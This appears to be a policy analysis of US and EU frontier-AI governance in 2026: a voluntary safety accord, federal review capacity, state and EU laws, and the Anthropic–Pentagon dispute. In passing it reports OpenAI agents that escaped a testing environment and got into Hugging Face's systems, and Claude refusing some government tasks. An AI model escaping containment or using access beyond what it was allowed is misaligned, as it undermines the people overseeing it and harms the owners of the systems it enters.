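Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and how well they are aligned, during both training and use. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
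3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the staff and the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It also provides for no common testing method or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its own method and auditor. The signatories accept only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

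Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* reports that some of the companies were already doing part of this. OpenAI, for example, had a board-level safety committee. Meta and xAI, which have had less outside scrutiny of their safety work, probably have more to do to meet the accord.

Biden obtained similar promises from AI companies in 2023, and the companies have a mixed record of keeping them. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that after Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the signatories whether they would stick to their commitments. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Companies had made progress on security and on attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but less on reporting publicly what their models could do. Companies tend to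 keep voluntary promises to do what they would have wanted to do anyway, and they have the least reason to want public reporting.

The new accord at least sets deadlines. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also due to announce by then how they will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and each will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

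Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has an auditor by New Year, but they will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor saw enough. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only a month to work before the board committee is due to meet.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise the same competition-law problems as a joint slowdown. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI down, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

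### The task force and the consumer regulator

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

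The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its membership may matter more than its report. In the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, said the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

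Ferguson's own agency, the FTC, does not rely only on voluntary cooperation. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, explains that the agency has broad authority over unfair or deceptive business practices and can go to court if a company ignores its formal demands for information.

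NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and that the agency expects to seek testimony from executives. The FTC also expects to examine METR, one of the few outside groups experienced in the work that the accord's auditors are supposed to do. It has announced no findings. Ferguson now has to investigate the developers while helping to lead a task force meant to keep them ahead of the rest of the world.

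### Reviews at the pace of releases

Suppose a developer releases four models in seven weeks, evenly spaced, and gives the government the full 30 days with each. That makes 4 × 30 = 120 days of review in 49 days, or about 2.4 reviews at once. Once this pace is established, officials always have two or three of the developer's models to examine. If three developers kept up the same pace, officials would have about seven reviews running at once.

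CAISI's present budget is too small for it to do that properly. By Transformer's count, it had about $15 million for 2026, including its usual $10 million and half of a two-year loan. Three developers at this pace would produce about 89 models a year. Even if CAISI spent all its money on them, it would have less than $170,000 for each, and it also has to test foreign models and help write standards. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. A bill that a House committee took up in June would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, or about $225,000 per model.

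The actual workload is lighter than this. Many releases are cheaper versions of existing models that the framework would probably leave out, and developers don't have to offer the full 30 days. The National Security Agency, a far larger organisation, leads the testing for hacking risks. But its tests don't cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control, and testing for those risks takes skilled staff too.

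Testing also takes more work now that models act as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The tester has to check every step, and there is still no standard process for this.

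### Models that stay inside the company

More staff would help only with the models that developers show to the government. According to Axios, officials at the August briefing encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This timing makes sense for judging a product, because a nearly finished model has roughly the safeguards that customers will get. It also means that a developer may have used the model internally for months before officials see it.

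The order counts its 30 days back from a planned release, so the period would never begin for a model that a developer keeps for its own use. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, but it does not have to. NDTV Profit reports that the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from a controlled testing environment. A review just before launch may come too late to catch such accidents, which can happen while a company is still testing a model.

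The accord covers more of a company's internal work, because its controls also apply during training. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord doesn't require the company to share them with the government. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them. The FTC can demand documents about internal models, but its focus is harm to consumers, and a model with no customers doesn't fit that focus well.

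Officials therefore have no regular way to learn how capable the best internal models are, how much they speed up a developer's research, or what safeguards apply to them. Developers publish some of this information when they choose to. Biden's 2023 order required them to report some of it to the government, but Trump revoked it in his first week back in office.

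## Legislation and the politics behind it

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model, publish a safety plan or report an accident. The binding rules come from the European Union and a few American states, and Congress is debating whether to override the state rules.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already bind the leading developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three laws define the models they cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

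| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Any company offering such a model in the EU | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
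| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, within the EU | No | No |

Only the European law lets a government take a decision away from a developer. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning its failure or misuse could cause harm on a very large scale. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, examine such models itself, order fixes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

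The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is short for general-purpose AI). Some of the requests asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can run its own evaluation.

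On 11 September, after the summer's hacking incidents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. A developer could no longer sell a recalled model in Europe, but could still sell it elsewhere and use it internally.

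In 2026, Europe delayed its AI law's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its rules for general-purpose models. Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, most of the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the package was still under negotiation, explained that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also cited a report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

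Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) describes a more basic limitation of the Act, which is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was one of these, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied to it. Of the six decisions, the Act covers release and safeguards fairly well, but it has much less effect on what a company trains and how it uses its models internally.

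SB 53 covers more of what happens inside the company, although it requires only information. A large developer must publish a framework that addresses the risks of using its own models internally. It must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months, which gives the state some of the information that federal officials lack. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and makes a developer liable for breaking its own framework. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons.

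The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315, which Huxiu notes applies to the development of a model as well as its release. These state laws require developers to explain how they decide about internal use, release and safeguards, but do not transfer any of the six decisions to a government.

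The state penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The European maximum is much larger, since 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. A developer might still take the state laws seriously, because a violation would be public and could help people who sue it for damages.

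### Congress and the states

The technology industry has spent two years asking the federal government to override state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The ban would not have replaced those laws with federal rules.

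President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to displace state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

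The group may well be right, but the pressure still had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled. Colorado's law dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the case is weak evidence of how California would respond to a similar challenge to SB 53.

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the most serious attempt to write a federal AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out its terms. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, giving them full access to company records and staff. Penalties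 would reach $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $300 million over three years, about ten times its usual budget.

In return, states would lose, for three years, the power to regulate how companies build AI, though they could still regulate how people use it. Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats objected, the Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

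Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into smaller bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven of them had passed the House science committee by September but none had reached the House floor. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews.

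As introduced, the FRONTIER Act also bars states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lawyers call this a ceiling. On 19 November Trahan proposed a floor instead, under which a state law survives if it protects the public better than the federal one. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and New York allowed only 24, New York's deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

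The midterm elections of 3 November fell between those two versions, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which would extend federal law to the internal use of models for the first time.

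Any bill that has not passed by early January lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If the president vetoes the bill and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

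Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes two academics on the prospects for legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the results of doing nothing and may cooperate. Trump's own accord with the developers allows its steps to be made law over time, which slightly supports Parthasarathy's view. A narrow bill requiring audits and incident reports would probably have the best chance, since the six companies have already promised some of that.

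Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them.

States can move sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. The industry therefore has more to gain from preemption, but Congress has become less likely to grant it.

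### What the developers propose

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want a federal law. They disagree about whether the government should be able to say no.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide how to proceed. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also proposes yearly audits, regular outside assessments of highly capable internal models, and preemption of state laws on the same risks.

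The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that under this plan the evaluation binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. If CAISI had too few staff, it would miss its deadlines and developers would release their models anyway. A later Congress could therefore weaken the law without amending it, by cutting CAISI's budget. OpenAI itself wants the requirement to start only once CAISI has enough expertise. If preemption took effect before then, states would lose their rules in exchange for a federal test that did not yet exist.

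Anthropic asked for more a week later. The company framework that accompanied Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing and for legal authority to block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks. At that stage, the authority would have applied to deployment.

On 30 November Amodei extended it to training and internal use, in five principles for legislation:

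- Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside every frontier company.
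- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without adequate safety and security.

OpenAI's plan leaves all six decisions with the developer, though the developer would have to make some of them in public. Amodei's plan would let the government overrule the developer on training, internal use and release, and in practice on safeguards too, because the developer would need adequate safeguards to get permission. It would leave permitted uses and profits largely to the developer.

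The two companies also differ on state law. In a passage that Zvi quotes with approval, Amodei says federal law should mainly set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He adds that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. OpenAI partly agrees, since it opposes blanket protection from liability.

Officials with the power to block models could misuse it by holding back a model because they disliked its developer or its answers to political questions. The classified reviews of 2026 have shown how little outsiders might learn about the reasons. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process, so that a developer can see the grounds for a decision and contest them. He does not say who would hear the appeal or how quickly, and a delay of a few months would cost a developer much of a model's commercial value.

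Weak enforcement is the opposite danger. Zvi supports the principles but doubts that audits and risk reports will constrain developers, because a company such as Meta or xAI could write a report that met the legal requirements without taking the exercise seriously. A regulator with the power to block a model could at least reject a poor report. That power is therefore the most important of the five proposals, but it is also the hardest to get through Congress.

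*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Some of his critics want much more than he proposes. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by again calling for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### How developers influence the rules

The state laws show how much companies can shape a rule through their existing practices, even before they lobby. The main duty in SB 53 and the RAISE Act is to publish a safety framework, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing. Legislators made this practice compulsory but left the content of the frameworks largely to the companies.

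California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before he signed it.

Companies have this influence partly because they know things that legislators don't. OpenAI's blueprint says that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and proposes that CAISI work with developers to create one. That is sensible, since only developers can see the relevant data, but it would also let them help design the measure that regulators later apply to them. A new bipartisan AI caucus in the House plans to draw on its members' contacts in industry,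 government and intelligence when an AI system malfunctions. Cohen told Stanton that the country needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own. A better-funded CAISI would be the obvious place for it.

Most ordinary lobbying seeks federal preemption of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA has a stronger argument in the number of state AI bills. It counted 1,134 in 2025, of which 131 became law, though very few of them concern frontier models. CCIA's lobbying does not always succeed, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite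 its request for a veto.

Developers and their investors also spend money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a political spending group that wants a single national standard with light rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

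Both groups set out to support candidates from both parties, so the Democratic victory does not show which group spent its money better. The FRONTIER Act is better evidence. Before the election, the bill would have limited what states could add, but sixteen days after the election, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Spending in favor of preemption did not prevent the proposal, though it may still influence how Republicans vote.

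### What the public wants

Americans tend to favour rules for AI, but they have little confidence in the ability of either government or AI developers to manage it. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Most respondents also wanted independent experts to test AI systems, and fewer chose the government.

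In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The three-point difference is hardly a preference for companies. These results fit a system of independent testing better than one in which officials or developers decide alone.

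Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026, and neither included a question on whether a government should be able to stop a model's release. More recently, more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, as Lau and colleagues report. But the question combined the two issues, so a voter angry about electricity bills counts the same as one worried about losing control of AI. Democrats can fairly claim a mandate to do something about AI, but they can't tell from the poll whether to start with frontier models.

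### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. In August 2026 he compared a proposed testing body to the government office where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He argued that models would wait in line for approval, China would win, and only large companies could afford the process.

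Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces the most specific version of the charge, a complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, when today's leading models use about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1% of the frontier could cover many smaller developers, and it falls further below the frontier every year.

Anthropic's public framework has a company-size test as well as a compute threshold. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A start-up that trained a model with 10²⁵ operations would be exempt unless it also met one of those financial tests. Critics are right that the compute threshold is too low to identify the frontier, but with the size test it would not shut out small firms. The complaint about small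 firms would be justified if a bill used the compute threshold alone.

The queue Sacks describes is a real risk under Amodei's plan but much less of one under OpenAI's, which sets a deadline. Combining the plans might work better than either alone, with a short deadline for ordinary reviews and a power to suspend it when testers find something dangerous. Large developers could still absorb the cost of audits more easily than a new competitor that had just crossed the revenue threshold.

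Hot Air also objects that Anthropic and its allies have funded or built much of the field that would supply the outside auditors. It offers little evidence that Anthropic or its allies control those auditors' findings, and METR's sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report counts against the idea. Still, qualified evaluators are few, and many know or have worked with people at the companies. A law could require auditors to disclose their funding and could have the government, rather than the developer, assign them.

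Chinese competition gives the incumbents a stronger motive, because cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the best American ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, describes the timing of the calls for a slowdown as "very suspicious", and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". OpenAI's blueprint gives them some grounds for concern, because it would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and American developers could obtain one far more easily than Chinese developers.

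Loke and von Thun both accept that many of the safety concerns are genuine. A company can believe in a danger and also benefit from a rule against it, so its motives do not settle whether the rule is a good one. It is more informative to look at whom the rule would burden. Amodei's waiting period would most hurt the developer with the best internal model, which would lose the most by not using that model for research. If Anthropic is in the lead, as its public models suggest, it is asking for a rule that would help its American rivals catch up. The rule would not slow Chinese developers, so Amodei pairs it with tighter limits on their access to chips.

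So far, the industry has succeeded most clearly at weakening or stopping rules, as with the veto of SB 1047. This also points to a different kind of capture from the one Sacks describes, in which companies use regulation to block rivals. The industry's largest campaign fund and its trade groups have pushed for fewer obligations, and no American law yet requires a licence, an approval or a waiting period that could keep a competitor out.

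## Military contracts and the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

American law mostly lets developers choose which uses of their models to allow, but a large customer can bargain for different terms, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2025. When the bargaining failed in early 2026, the Pentagon shut the company out of military work, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

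### What a military customer can change

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work, in March 2025, before their dispute began. Anthropic's usage policy for the military had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

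Putting a model on classified systems also gives the customer most of the control over it. After Anthropic delivers the finished model, the company can't read users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it. If the contract bans a use, Anthropic has to trust the Pentagon to respect the ban. Anthropic's practical influence comes earlier, in training, when it decides what the model will refuse to do.

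The Pentagon can also affect what other companies buy, because many businesses that use AI sell to the military. If it bars contractors from using a supplier's product in their military work, they have to keep the product separate from that work or stop using it altogether. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company feared that a full ban would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

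### From contract to ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack a target without a person deciding.

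Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon, given the harm a mistake could cause. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Anthropic was the only supplier that refused to accept it.

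Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, its negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the company did not act to stop it. Even so, a commander could reasonably worry about having to call a supplier during a battle.

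Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and rents computing capacity to Anthropic.

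Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, because challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

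| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas and Rao; Judge Henderson dissenting) |
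| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| In force in early December | No | Yes |

Lin held that the older law deals with covert acts such as planting malicious code, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She also found the evidence slim. The Pentagon's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, although the department's own rules call for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

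The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, the 2018 law. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may manipulate the design or operation of a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which changes how Claude works. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude every time it trains a new version, whatever its reasons. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

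The majority also thought the Pentagon had practical grounds for concern. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and the argument over the overseas operation left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

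This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The government often cited a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that case involved the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The government no longer argued that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in military hands. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The remaining danger was that a future version would refuse military tasks, and the Pentagon could at least look for such refusals in its own tests. The court accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude.

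Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had read the law far too broadly. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the items before it. Here, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she would limit it to subversive or deceptive interference. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor whose lawful restrictions the secretary dislikes must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

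The wording of the 2018 law partly supports each side. Congress could have copied the older law, but it chose "any person" over "an adversary" and "manipulate" over "subvert", which favours the majority. But if any deliberate change to a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes a related criticism, that the court relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

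The consequences favour Henderson more clearly. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that an ordinary software company could also qualify as a risk, because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. A definition that covers nearly every supplier does little to identify the dangerous ones, so the secretary decides which suppliers to label. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the models the Pentagon would use instead are black boxes too.

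The two rulings can both stand because they interpret different laws, but they are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin noted that the Pentagon had also accepted the two limits for years, while praising Claude, and that nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. Hegseth's ultimatum, which tied the ban to the contract term, supports the D.C. Circuit's view. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from all military contractors, even for civilian business, supports Lin's, because the Pentagon could have switched to a different chatbot without it.

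### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider its ruling. Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, and that the court ignored evidence of retaliation.

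A week later, 17 former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties backed the request for a rehearing. They argued that the Pentagon had reached its conclusion first and supplied the reasons afterwards, which is consistent with Hegseth issuing his determination four days after his post. On 18 November the government opposed the rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to nearly any software supplier.

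Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and this one involves military judgment, to which judges usually defer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active conflict. By early December the court had not announced a decision on the rehearing.

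Until it does, the FASCSA designation stands. Contractors can't use Claude to carry out Pentagon contracts that contain the ban, but it is unclear how far the ban extends, for example whether it covers accounting software that runs on Claude and supports military work only indirectly. Some firms will probably remove Anthropic's products entirely rather than work out which uses are banned, according to the National Law Review's analysis.

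### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI had each won Pentagon awards in mid-2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a new agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

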